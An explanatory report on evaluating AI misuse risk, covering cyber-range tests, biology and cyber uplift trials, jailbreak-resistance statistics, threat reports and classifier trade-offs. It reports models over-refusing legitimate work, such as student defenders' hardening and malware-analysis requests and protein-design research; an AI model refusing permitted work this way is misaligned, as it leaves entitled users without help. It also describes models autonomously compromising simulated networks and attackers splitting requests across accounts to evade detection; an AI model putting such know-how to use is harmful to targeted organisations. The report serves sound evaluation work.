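A tester with good access and freedom to publish still has to decide what to measure. Testers can measure how far the model gets in an attack by itself, or compare people who have the model with people who don't. They can also try to break the safeguards, and developers can look at what criminals have already done with earlier models. None of these methods measures how much harm a release will add, which is what a developer most wants to know. The results can also seem to contradict each other. By early 2026, models were beating experts on biology tests, yet a careful trial found little sign that they helped novices finish related work in a laboratory.

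### Capability tests

A capability test gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds. In biology, the tasks are mostly questions or computer work. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that require both biology and software skills, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. In cybersecurity, testers can also let a model attack a whole simulated network, known as a cyber range.

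In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for corporate work, management and research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but for Zero Energy AISI followed good defensive practice and planted no way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI told them only that their objective was to take control of the research systems.

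GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the range, and that the fastest run cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

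Progress had been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, a small and weakly defended network called The Last Ones. AISI reported that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

A small improvement in reliability may help explain the jump from no successes to 11 out of 11. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and a model that can't get past one of them fails. If it completes each of $k$ steps with probability $q$, its chance of finishing is $q^k$. In a 32-step attack, a model that is 90% reliable at each step finishes 3% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable finishes 52% of the time. This is a rough illustration, because real models can go back and retry, but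 it explains why a predecessor's complete failure is poor evidence that the next model will fail too. Evaluators can get an earlier warning by counting how many steps a model completes.

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results don't reflect what a member of the public could do, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out. They matter most for people who wouldn't face the safeguards, such as a dishonest user who passed vetting or someone who has stolen the weights. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, so they aren't an upper limit.

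The lack of active defenders is harder to allow for. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for alarms or responding to them, so a model could set off any number without consequences. In a real company, a 15-hour attack gives a good security team 15 hours to notice something odd and cut the attacker off. The 12 successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can find a way through such a network, but not that it can do so unnoticed. The test is probably fairly realistic in this respect for a small firm with no one on duty at night, but it could greatly overstate the danger to a bank, and these runs can't show by how much.

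Zero Energy differed from a real network in other ways. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they skipped a stage AISI had meant to test. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons. But the network had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which can make an attacker's job easier.

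OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity rating includes models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported this rating for both Astra models. That seems reasonable given what the models achieved, although people would normally be defending a hardened target.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap harness, which is software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Attackers can build their own harnesses, and they have more time to do so than most testers get before a release.

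Testers often grade tasks by difficulty to see how much room for improvement is left. Irregular did this with real software and hardware in a set of tests called FrontierCyber, and gives these success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Despite the zeros in the last row, the elite challenges may be less of a barrier to models than their name implies. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Either there were too few challenges to give stable rates, or the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models.

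A test that a model always passes has the opposite problem. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. No model can score higher, so ExploitBench will not distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a much more dangerous successor. Zero Energy may already be in the same position.

### How an uplift trial works

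AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. An uplift trial does. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and set both the same task. One group has the model along with ordinary tools such as a search engine, while the other has only the ordinary tools. The difference between the two success rates estimates the uplift:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{x_1}{n_1} - \frac{x_0}{n_0}$$

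Here $x_1$ of the $n_1$ people with the model succeed, and $x_0$ of the $n_0$ people without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more skilled or determined than those who don't, and would have done better anyway.

Take an invented trial with 60 people in each group. Nine succeed with the model (15%) and six without it (10%), so the estimated uplift is five percentage points. But three extra successes could easily be luck. Writing $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the two success rates, the usual 95% interval is

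$$\hat{u} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

which comes to 5 ± 12 points, or about −7 to +17.

The researchers would report no statistically significant uplift, because the interval includes zero. But it also includes an uplift of 17 percentage points, which would raise the success rate from 10% to 27%. The trial therefore can't distinguish a useless model from one that more than doubles an attacker's chances. If the true uplift were five percentage points, researchers would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer can conclude that uplift is small only if the top of the interval is below the uplift it would consider dangerous.

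Even a very large trial would miss some uplift that matters. If a model raised the chance of completing a terrible weapon from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would most likely produce no successes. For the worst harms, researchers therefore have to study easier tasks and judge how well those tasks represent the real one.

### Biology trials

The first biology trials tested written work, such as planning and finding information, rather than laboratory work. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published one in 2024. Later studies often had only 8 to 10 participants, but small trials could still influence a release. In Anthropic's trials, Claude 4 gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety category.

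The largest laboratory trial so far came from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks represented the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

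The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Very few people in either group did.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1.4 points |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points |
| Growing cells, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | +17.2 points |

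The interval formula gives a range of about −9 to +6 points for the first row, but it is only approximate with so few successes. Hong and colleagues use a ratio instead, and find that the true effect could be anything from dividing the success rate by four to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small for the difficulty of its tasks. When planning it, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. A survey of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because actual success was so rare, a model that doubled the odds of success would have produced a significant result only about 36% of the time.

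The model group did better on some of the other measures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group than in the other group reached the step, though these results aren't independent, because somebody who fails an early step can't reach the later ones. The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to the AI models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance. The models of mid-2025 most likely helped a little, and the trial is evidence against a very large effect on untrained people working for eight weeks.

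Participants with and without access to the models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The tasks left out some steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project. The success rates could therefore overstate how often a real attack would succeed. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with others or already have some training. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered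 the main measure in advance and judged samples blind, which left little room for a funder to influence the result.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) weakens one popular explanation for the result, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing something and can't easily learn from text. If that explanation were right, better models wouldn't change much. The researchers, from SecureBio and RAND, went back through participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing anything by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group were counted as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the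 wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%.

The rate for everyone might be lower, because the 29 who chose well may also have been better with their hands. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice at the computer stage, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 2025 result could therefore be a poor guide to current models, even if the practical work is still as hard as it was.

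A trial done entirely on computers found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

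The paper gives an overall figure of 4.16, but it also describes a roughly fourfold improvement on one task set as the most extreme case. An average can't be higher than the most extreme case, so the overall figure may be a ratio of odds rather than of scores. If so, a novice who would otherwise score 10% would reach about 32%, not 42%. That is still a large effect. The trial had only 57 participants, and ten of them supplied the answers to the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models.

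The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were sometimes making the answers worse. Uplift can therefore grow without a new model, as users learn when to trust the one they have.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests from these two trials that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The results fit this interpretation, but the trials also set very different standards for success, since answering a question correctly is one step, while the laboratory participants had to get weeks of work right. Physical work may also become less of a barrier as laboratories automate. In one *ABC-Bench* experiment, a fairly small OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA.

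A developer needs more than a precise estimate of uplift to predict how much harm a model will cause. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. They presumably thought that most of the risk comes from things the trial doesn't measure, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak and whether skilled groups could do so without a model. The doubling is a forecast, not a measurement, but a developer has to make a judgement of this kind to base a release decision on a trial.

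### A cyber trial and its retest

UK AISI commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 157 people attempt practice attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most estimates of how much the models helped people complete a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest of the three attacks, the completion rate with a model was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without a model.

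An uplift estimate is close to useless when nobody succeeds with or without the model. The measured uplift is zero, but the model may still have brought people much closer to succeeding. Aguirre and colleagues found that the models helped novices most at the start. They call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to give people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. This matters if giving up early is the main thing that holds potential attackers back.

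RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run programs and carry out a task by itself, using publicly available models from early 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the original trial had eight hours. The person running Claude Code gave simple instructions with no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

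The retest wasn't a randomised trial, but the difference in results is hard to dismiss. For the harder attacks, success without a model was close to zero, and anyone able to install Claude Code could now expect to succeed, so uplift on those challenges was close to its maximum of 100 percentage points. The original trial ended in January and the retest used models available in April, so the "mostly insignificant" result was out of date within about three months, before RAND published it.

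Slow trials will keep running into this problem. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would more than triple between the start of the RAND trial and its publication. One remedy is to reuse the results from the group without a model, which change slowly, and repeat only the part with the model, as RAND in effect did. This works as long as the challenges stay the same and the new users resemble the old ones.

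RAND's practice targets, like AISI's networks, had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need them, and that they may have AI tools of their own. They acknowledge that this would cost much more and that the results would depend on how good the defenders were. That would make models harder to compare, but the tests would come closer to measuring the danger after defenders have adapted.

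### Tests of safeguards

Capability tests and uplift trials often switch safeguards off, so testers measure how much protection the safeguards add by trying to get past them. The simplest measure is the share of attempts the model declines. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The newer model resists more attempts, but an attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If attempts were independent, the average number needed for one success would rise from about 2.4 to about 12, and someone who tried 30 times against the newer model would still have a 93% chance of success. The measured success rate also depends on which attempts the developer included. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier tests and against new attempts by automated attackers. A model can improve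 greatly against earlier jailbreaks without becoming much harder to break in a new way.

A better measure is how much time, money and skill a person needs before the first success. If getting past the safeguards takes an afternoon, they will stop few people other than curious teenagers. If it takes a team several months, most criminals will do something else, and the developer has a chance to notice the team's accounts. Among the ordinary users in the RAND trial, half of those with a model ran into refusals, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests. The safeguards slowed them down, which has some value, but didn't stop them. In the computer-based biology trial, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

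Effort is easy to state when a tester succeeds. When nobody succeeds, a developer can still put a limit on the success rate. If each attempt works with probability $p$, setting the chance of $n$ independent failures to 5% gives the largest success rate that is reasonably compatible with them:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 failed attempts, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. But a popular model could easily face 100,000 attempts, and 1% of those would be 1,000 successes. By the same arithmetic, AISI's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22% (the shortcut gives 3/12, or 25%, which is slightly too high for so few runs).

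The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts don't affect one another. But attackers learn from refusals, so their hundredth attempt is likely to be better than their first.

For example, suppose 100 volunteers make ten attempts each and all of them fail. The rule puts the success rate at no more than 0.3% per attempt, so someone who tries 200 times would have at most a 45% chance of succeeding. Now suppose people improve with practice, and their chance of success is 0.01% on the first attempt, 0.02% on the second and so on. There would still be a 58% chance that every volunteer fails, because each stops after ten attempts, but someone who tries 200 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding.

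Counting people is safer than counting attempts. If ten skilled testers each work for 40 hours and all fail, the sample is ten, and up to 26% of similar testers might succeed in the same time. This claim is much weaker than one based on their thousands of individual requests, but it is better justified. It still cannot be extended to someone who works for 400 hours. The ten testers may not be fully independent either if they trained together or read the same published jailbreaks, because they would tend to miss the same things.

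Once someone posts a universal jailbreak, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy it. An average over attackers hides this, so a developer should pay most attention to the fastest success by any capable tester. The 15.5% success rate at DEF CON in 2023 came from people who had 50 minutes each, so it could not have shown how long a determined expert would need. Developers also have to weigh effort against severity, because a month's work that yields one vague answer is a much smaller problem than an hour's work that gets the model to help with a whole class of dangerous tasks.

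### Records of real misuse

Testers have to imagine what attackers will try, but developers that host their own models can see some of what attackers actually do, and they publish part of it in threat reports. In 2026, Anthropic analysed 13,873 observations of malicious activity on its generally available models and matched all of them to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. But the catalogue didn't yet have categories for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers and determined how fast and how widely they operated.

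A list of techniques would therefore miss what matters most about a dangerous user. It would not distinguish someone who wants help trying a known type of attack once from someone who is using a model to run it against hundreds of targets. Anthropic says it has already updated its classifiers based on what it learned. Outside testers could also use such findings to check whether their practice tasks resemble real attacks.

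The total of 13,873 is much less useful as an estimate of how common misuse is. It counts observations, and one busy attacker can produce many of them. It also depends on how much misuse the developer detects. If a developer detects 10% of misuse one year and 20% the next, its count will double even if attackers do the same things. A small number in a threat report could mean that there is little misuse or that the developer is poor at finding it.

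The most skilled attackers are probably the hardest to detect. An attacker who splits a project into innocent-looking requests and spreads them over several accounts and different companies' models may not give any one developer enough evidence to recognise the attack. Developers also can't tell from their records how many attempts did any damage, or whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model. A criminal who asks a model to write a program may have been able to write it anyway, in which case the model saved some time but didn't make the attack more likely to succeed.

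Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and security analysts build a shared database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity elsewhere. The database could help fill in the missing outcomes if investigators could use it to check whether a model had played a part in a real break-in. But competing companies would have to share sensitive records about their users, and the database would cover only the models they host.

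Developers get no such records from open-weight models. An AISI analysis covering models up to February 2026 found that open-weight models were closer to the leading closed ones than in 2025, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI warned, however, that they might not match the more recent jumps in ability. As the gap narrows, attackers can more easily switch to open-weight models when a hosted service closes their accounts. The service's developer would then record less misuse, even if the attackers had only moved to models it couldn't monitor.

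## Estimating what safeguards cost legitimate users

The harmless requests that a safeguard blocks are easier to overlook than the harmful ones it lets through, because somebody can report a jailbreak, while a student who can't get help securing a server just does something else. Published estimates of how much legitimate use safeguards block range from one session in 2,000 to more than half of all safe requests. They differ mostly because of who was asking and what they asked for.

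### Two error rates and one threshold

A safeguard can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one. A typical classifier scores each exchange by how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks any exchange that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

To see the whole trade-off, imagine a graph with the share of harmless requests blocked along the bottom and the share of harmful requests blocked up the side. Each threshold gives one point, and together the points form a curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system blocks nothing, to the top right, where it blocks everything. A classifier that scored requests at random would follow the straight diagonal between them. A good one rises steeply at first, because the requests with the highest scores are mostly harmful, and then flattens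 as each further attacker costs more and more legitimate users. A better classifier has a higher curve. One common summary of a point on the curve, Youden's J, is its height above the diagonal:

$$J = \text{share of harmful requests blocked} - \text{share of harmless requests blocked}$$

A perfect safeguard scores 1, and one that blocks everything scores 0, the same as one that blocks nothing.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic chose the classifier thresholds for one of its systems. Anthropic tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from a public collection of real chats.

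### Why a small error rate can block many people

Attackers are rare, so even a low error rate can block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its safeguard catches 95% of the malicious sessions and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 attackers and blocks 9,999 legitimate sessions, or about 105 for each attacker. In general, if a share $m$ of sessions is malicious, and the safeguard blocks a share $c$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

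$$\frac{\text{legitimate sessions blocked}}{\text{attackers stopped}} = \frac{(1-m)\,f}{m\,c}$$

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the ratio from 105 to about 11, while catching every attacker instead of 95% of them would reduce it only to 100. The ratio also depends heavily on $m$, which developers know least about because their threat reports include only the misuse they detect. If 10 of the million sessions were malicious instead of 100, the safeguard would block more than 1,000 legitimate sessions for each attacker it caught.

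An average can also understate how many legitimate sessions a stricter threshold blocks for each additional attacker it stops. If the developer lowers the threshold so that the safeguard catches 99% of attackers and blocks 2% of legitimate sessions, the average rises to about 200 legitimate sessions blocked per attacker stopped. But the change stops only four more attackers and blocks another 9,999 legitimate sessions, or about 2,500 for each additional attacker. That could still be worthwhile to stop four people capable of making a biological weapon, but hardly to stop four spammers.

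### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2024 and 2025 sacrificed a lot of usefulness to prevent misuse. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

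The 3,000 hours of failed attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show that the later version, which refused 0.38% of traffic, would withstand the same attacks. The later version also covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, the safeguard refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much. The 0.38% figure represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

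*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. A detector that uses very little computation reads numbers the model has already computed while answering. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block. This changed the trade-off, because a false alarm from the detector uses a little computing time instead of causing a refusal. The table compares this system with three others. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

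| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cheap detector, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

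The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute, but the improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The jailbreak rate in the last row rests on a single success in about 198,000 attempts. If the final system were no stronger than the one above it, there would be a nearly even chance of seeing at most one success.

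Refusing 0.05% of all traffic means refusing one session in 2,000, but most people never ask about anything close to a weapon, so the rate could be much higher for sessions about biology or chemistry. If one session in 200 involved those subjects and all the refusals fell on those sessions, the safeguard would refuse 10% of them. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute detector, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than other classifiers did.

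### Refusals at a student defence competition

Security defenders are another group whose ordinary work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which built the testing platform for DEF CON in 2023. The competition had authorised the students' work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

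In tests of three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. The rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a machine to leave fewer ways in), 34.3% about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about reading logs.

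The models refused requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests (30.5% against 11.2%). The paper describes the other requests as semantically equivalent, but they were only requests without those words, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap. The words alone predicted refusals poorly. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them by the area under a curve like the one described above, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program given only the keywords and any claim of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, not just those containing particular words.

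Models refused students more often when they said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning the competition (21.8% against 11.6%). Attackers often make the same claim, so training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests that include it. When the researchers removed these statements from the requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the raw comparison because the tasks stayed the same. However, the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones the models had refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try unchanged. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both a keyword and a claim of authorisation appears to rest on only about ten requests, judging from the other rates in the paper.

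The researchers' method of identifying refusals adds more uncertainty. They searched the responses for phrases such as "I can't help" and "could be misused for", so a full answer with a warning at the end could count as a refusal. To check the method, three of the authors read 200 responses. The search matched the majority's judgment on 80% of them, but it labelled 50% as refusals, while the readers labelled 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds.

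The search's errors may have little effect on the overall refusal rate. The search flagged half of the sample as refusals but only 12.2% of the full data, so the sample must have contained unusually many flagged responses. The published figures imply that about 35 of the sample's 100 flagged responses were not refusals, and that the search missed about five refusals among the other 100. If the same error rates apply to the full data, where unflagged responses are far more numerous, the two kinds of error roughly cancel out and the overall rate stays close to 12%. The rates for particular tasks are less certain. For example, a genuine answer about malware is more likely than most to include a warning, which the search could wrongly count as a refusal.

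### Whether current models do the same

None of the three models is current, so the exact rates are of little use for a release decision today. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on ten newer models in November. For each of 430 known software flaws, they made three separate requests, asking the model to find and explain the flaw, to write a small demonstration that it exists, and to write a working attack. Three security experts judged how much work an attacker would still need to do after getting each demonstration. The main analysis counted the 430 explanations and the 157 less dangerous demonstrations as safe, and everything else as risky.

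Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% (GPT-6 Astra) and 62% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the safe ones, including all of the less dangerous demonstrations. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did some of the risky work but distinguished poorly between risky and safe requests.

Of the safeguards tested, GPT-6 Astra had the best balance, with a J of 0.724. A rule that answered every request for an explanation and refused everything else would have scored 0.733, even though it ignores how dangerous a particular demonstration is. This supports Campbell and colleagues' main claim that safeguards respond more to what a request resembles than to the harm it could do. But a perfect score isn't a realistic goal, because pairs of experts agreed only 82% of the time on whether a demonstration was safe or risky.

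The source of the refusals has changed, however. Campbell and colleagues looked for refusals in the models' own output, whereas 99.5% of the closed models' refusals in 2026 came from the providers' filters, which either stopped the session or switched it to another model. A developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model, so these false positives should be easier to fix.

The finding about authorisation carries over only partly. Saebo and colleagues tested five models on 50 of the flaws, adding explanations such as a course assignment or a security test for a client. With an explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 answered between 37% and 51% of safe requests, compared with 53% without one. Three models hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra refused as few as 21% of risky requests when given an explanation, compared with 54.5% without one.

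GPT-5.6 Terra's result shows why a developer might want its safeguards to ignore such claims, since anyone can type one. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that safeguards should instead judge the technical content of a request, weighing the harm the answer could do against its value for defence and how often legitimate users need it. The last factor accounts for the base rate, because a request that thousands of administrators make every day is rarely malicious. A developer that wants to consider a user's identity has to check it, which is the purpose of vetted access.

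These high refusal rates apply to work close to the boundary, not to computer security in general. For *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent real questions from a public security forum to eight models, which answered nearly all of the clearly harmless ones. A developer could therefore report a refusal rate near zero or above 50% for the same kind of safeguard, depending on which questions it tests.

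### Scoring misuse and over-refusal together

A model can look safe just by refusing a lot, so some benchmarks also measure how often it refuses harmless requests. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experienced red teamers wrote 500 prompts designed to get dangerous help with weapons, political violence or crime. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a historical account of a famous robbery instead of a plan to repeat it. Three AI judges answered four to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful content of each response. The risk score is the average share of "yes" answers, and the over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

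Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public leaderboard, uses a larger set of prompts. These are some of its results for older models:

| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 54.89 | 1.38% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

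Across the 26 models in the original paper, those that refused more harmless prompts usually had lower risk scores, but the trade-off varied between models. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave up a good deal of protection for fewer refusals. Claude 4 Opus then did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both measures, which is consistent with an improvement in the trade-off itself.

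The over-refusal scores probably understate how often models wrongly refuse specialists, because a test question about a historical robbery is easier to recognise as harmless than most requests from a security team. Knight and colleagues left out cyberattacks, partly because they couldn't separate legitimate from harmful uses.

The way the leaderboard treats providers' filters is a more serious problem for its results on recent models, such as the risk scores of 13.43 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 15.60 for Claude Fable 5.2. The leaderboard counts a response as having no risk if a filter blocks a harmful prompt, but doesn't count a refusal if the filter blocks a harmless one. A service whose filter blocked everything would therefore get perfect scores for both risk and over-refusal. Filters caused almost all the closed models' refusals in CyberDualEval, so the over-refusal score may now miss most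 of the refusals users experience.

Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute have since extended the benchmark in *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026). It uses 1,235 pairs of prompts in English and Korean, and gives the most dangerous kinds of content three times the weight of general information. Models gave less help with harmful requests in Korean than in English, so a trade-off measured in one language may not hold in another. The over-refusal score still counts every refused prompt equally, however valuable the answer would have been.

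In biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks in three versions: one about a human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one about a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J (0.787) but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and refused the most sensitive requests no more often, so on this test its extra caution burdened users without adding measurable protection.

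RefusalBench's method of calculating J is open to question, though, because it counts refusals in the toxin and pathogen group as correct even though those prompts described legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of a treatment, so part of a high score may come from blocking medical work. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 separate prompts with no legitimate framing, which three models almost never refused. Comparing refusals on those prompts with refusals on ordinary research would better test whether a safeguard distinguishes between the two.

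### What refusal rates leave out

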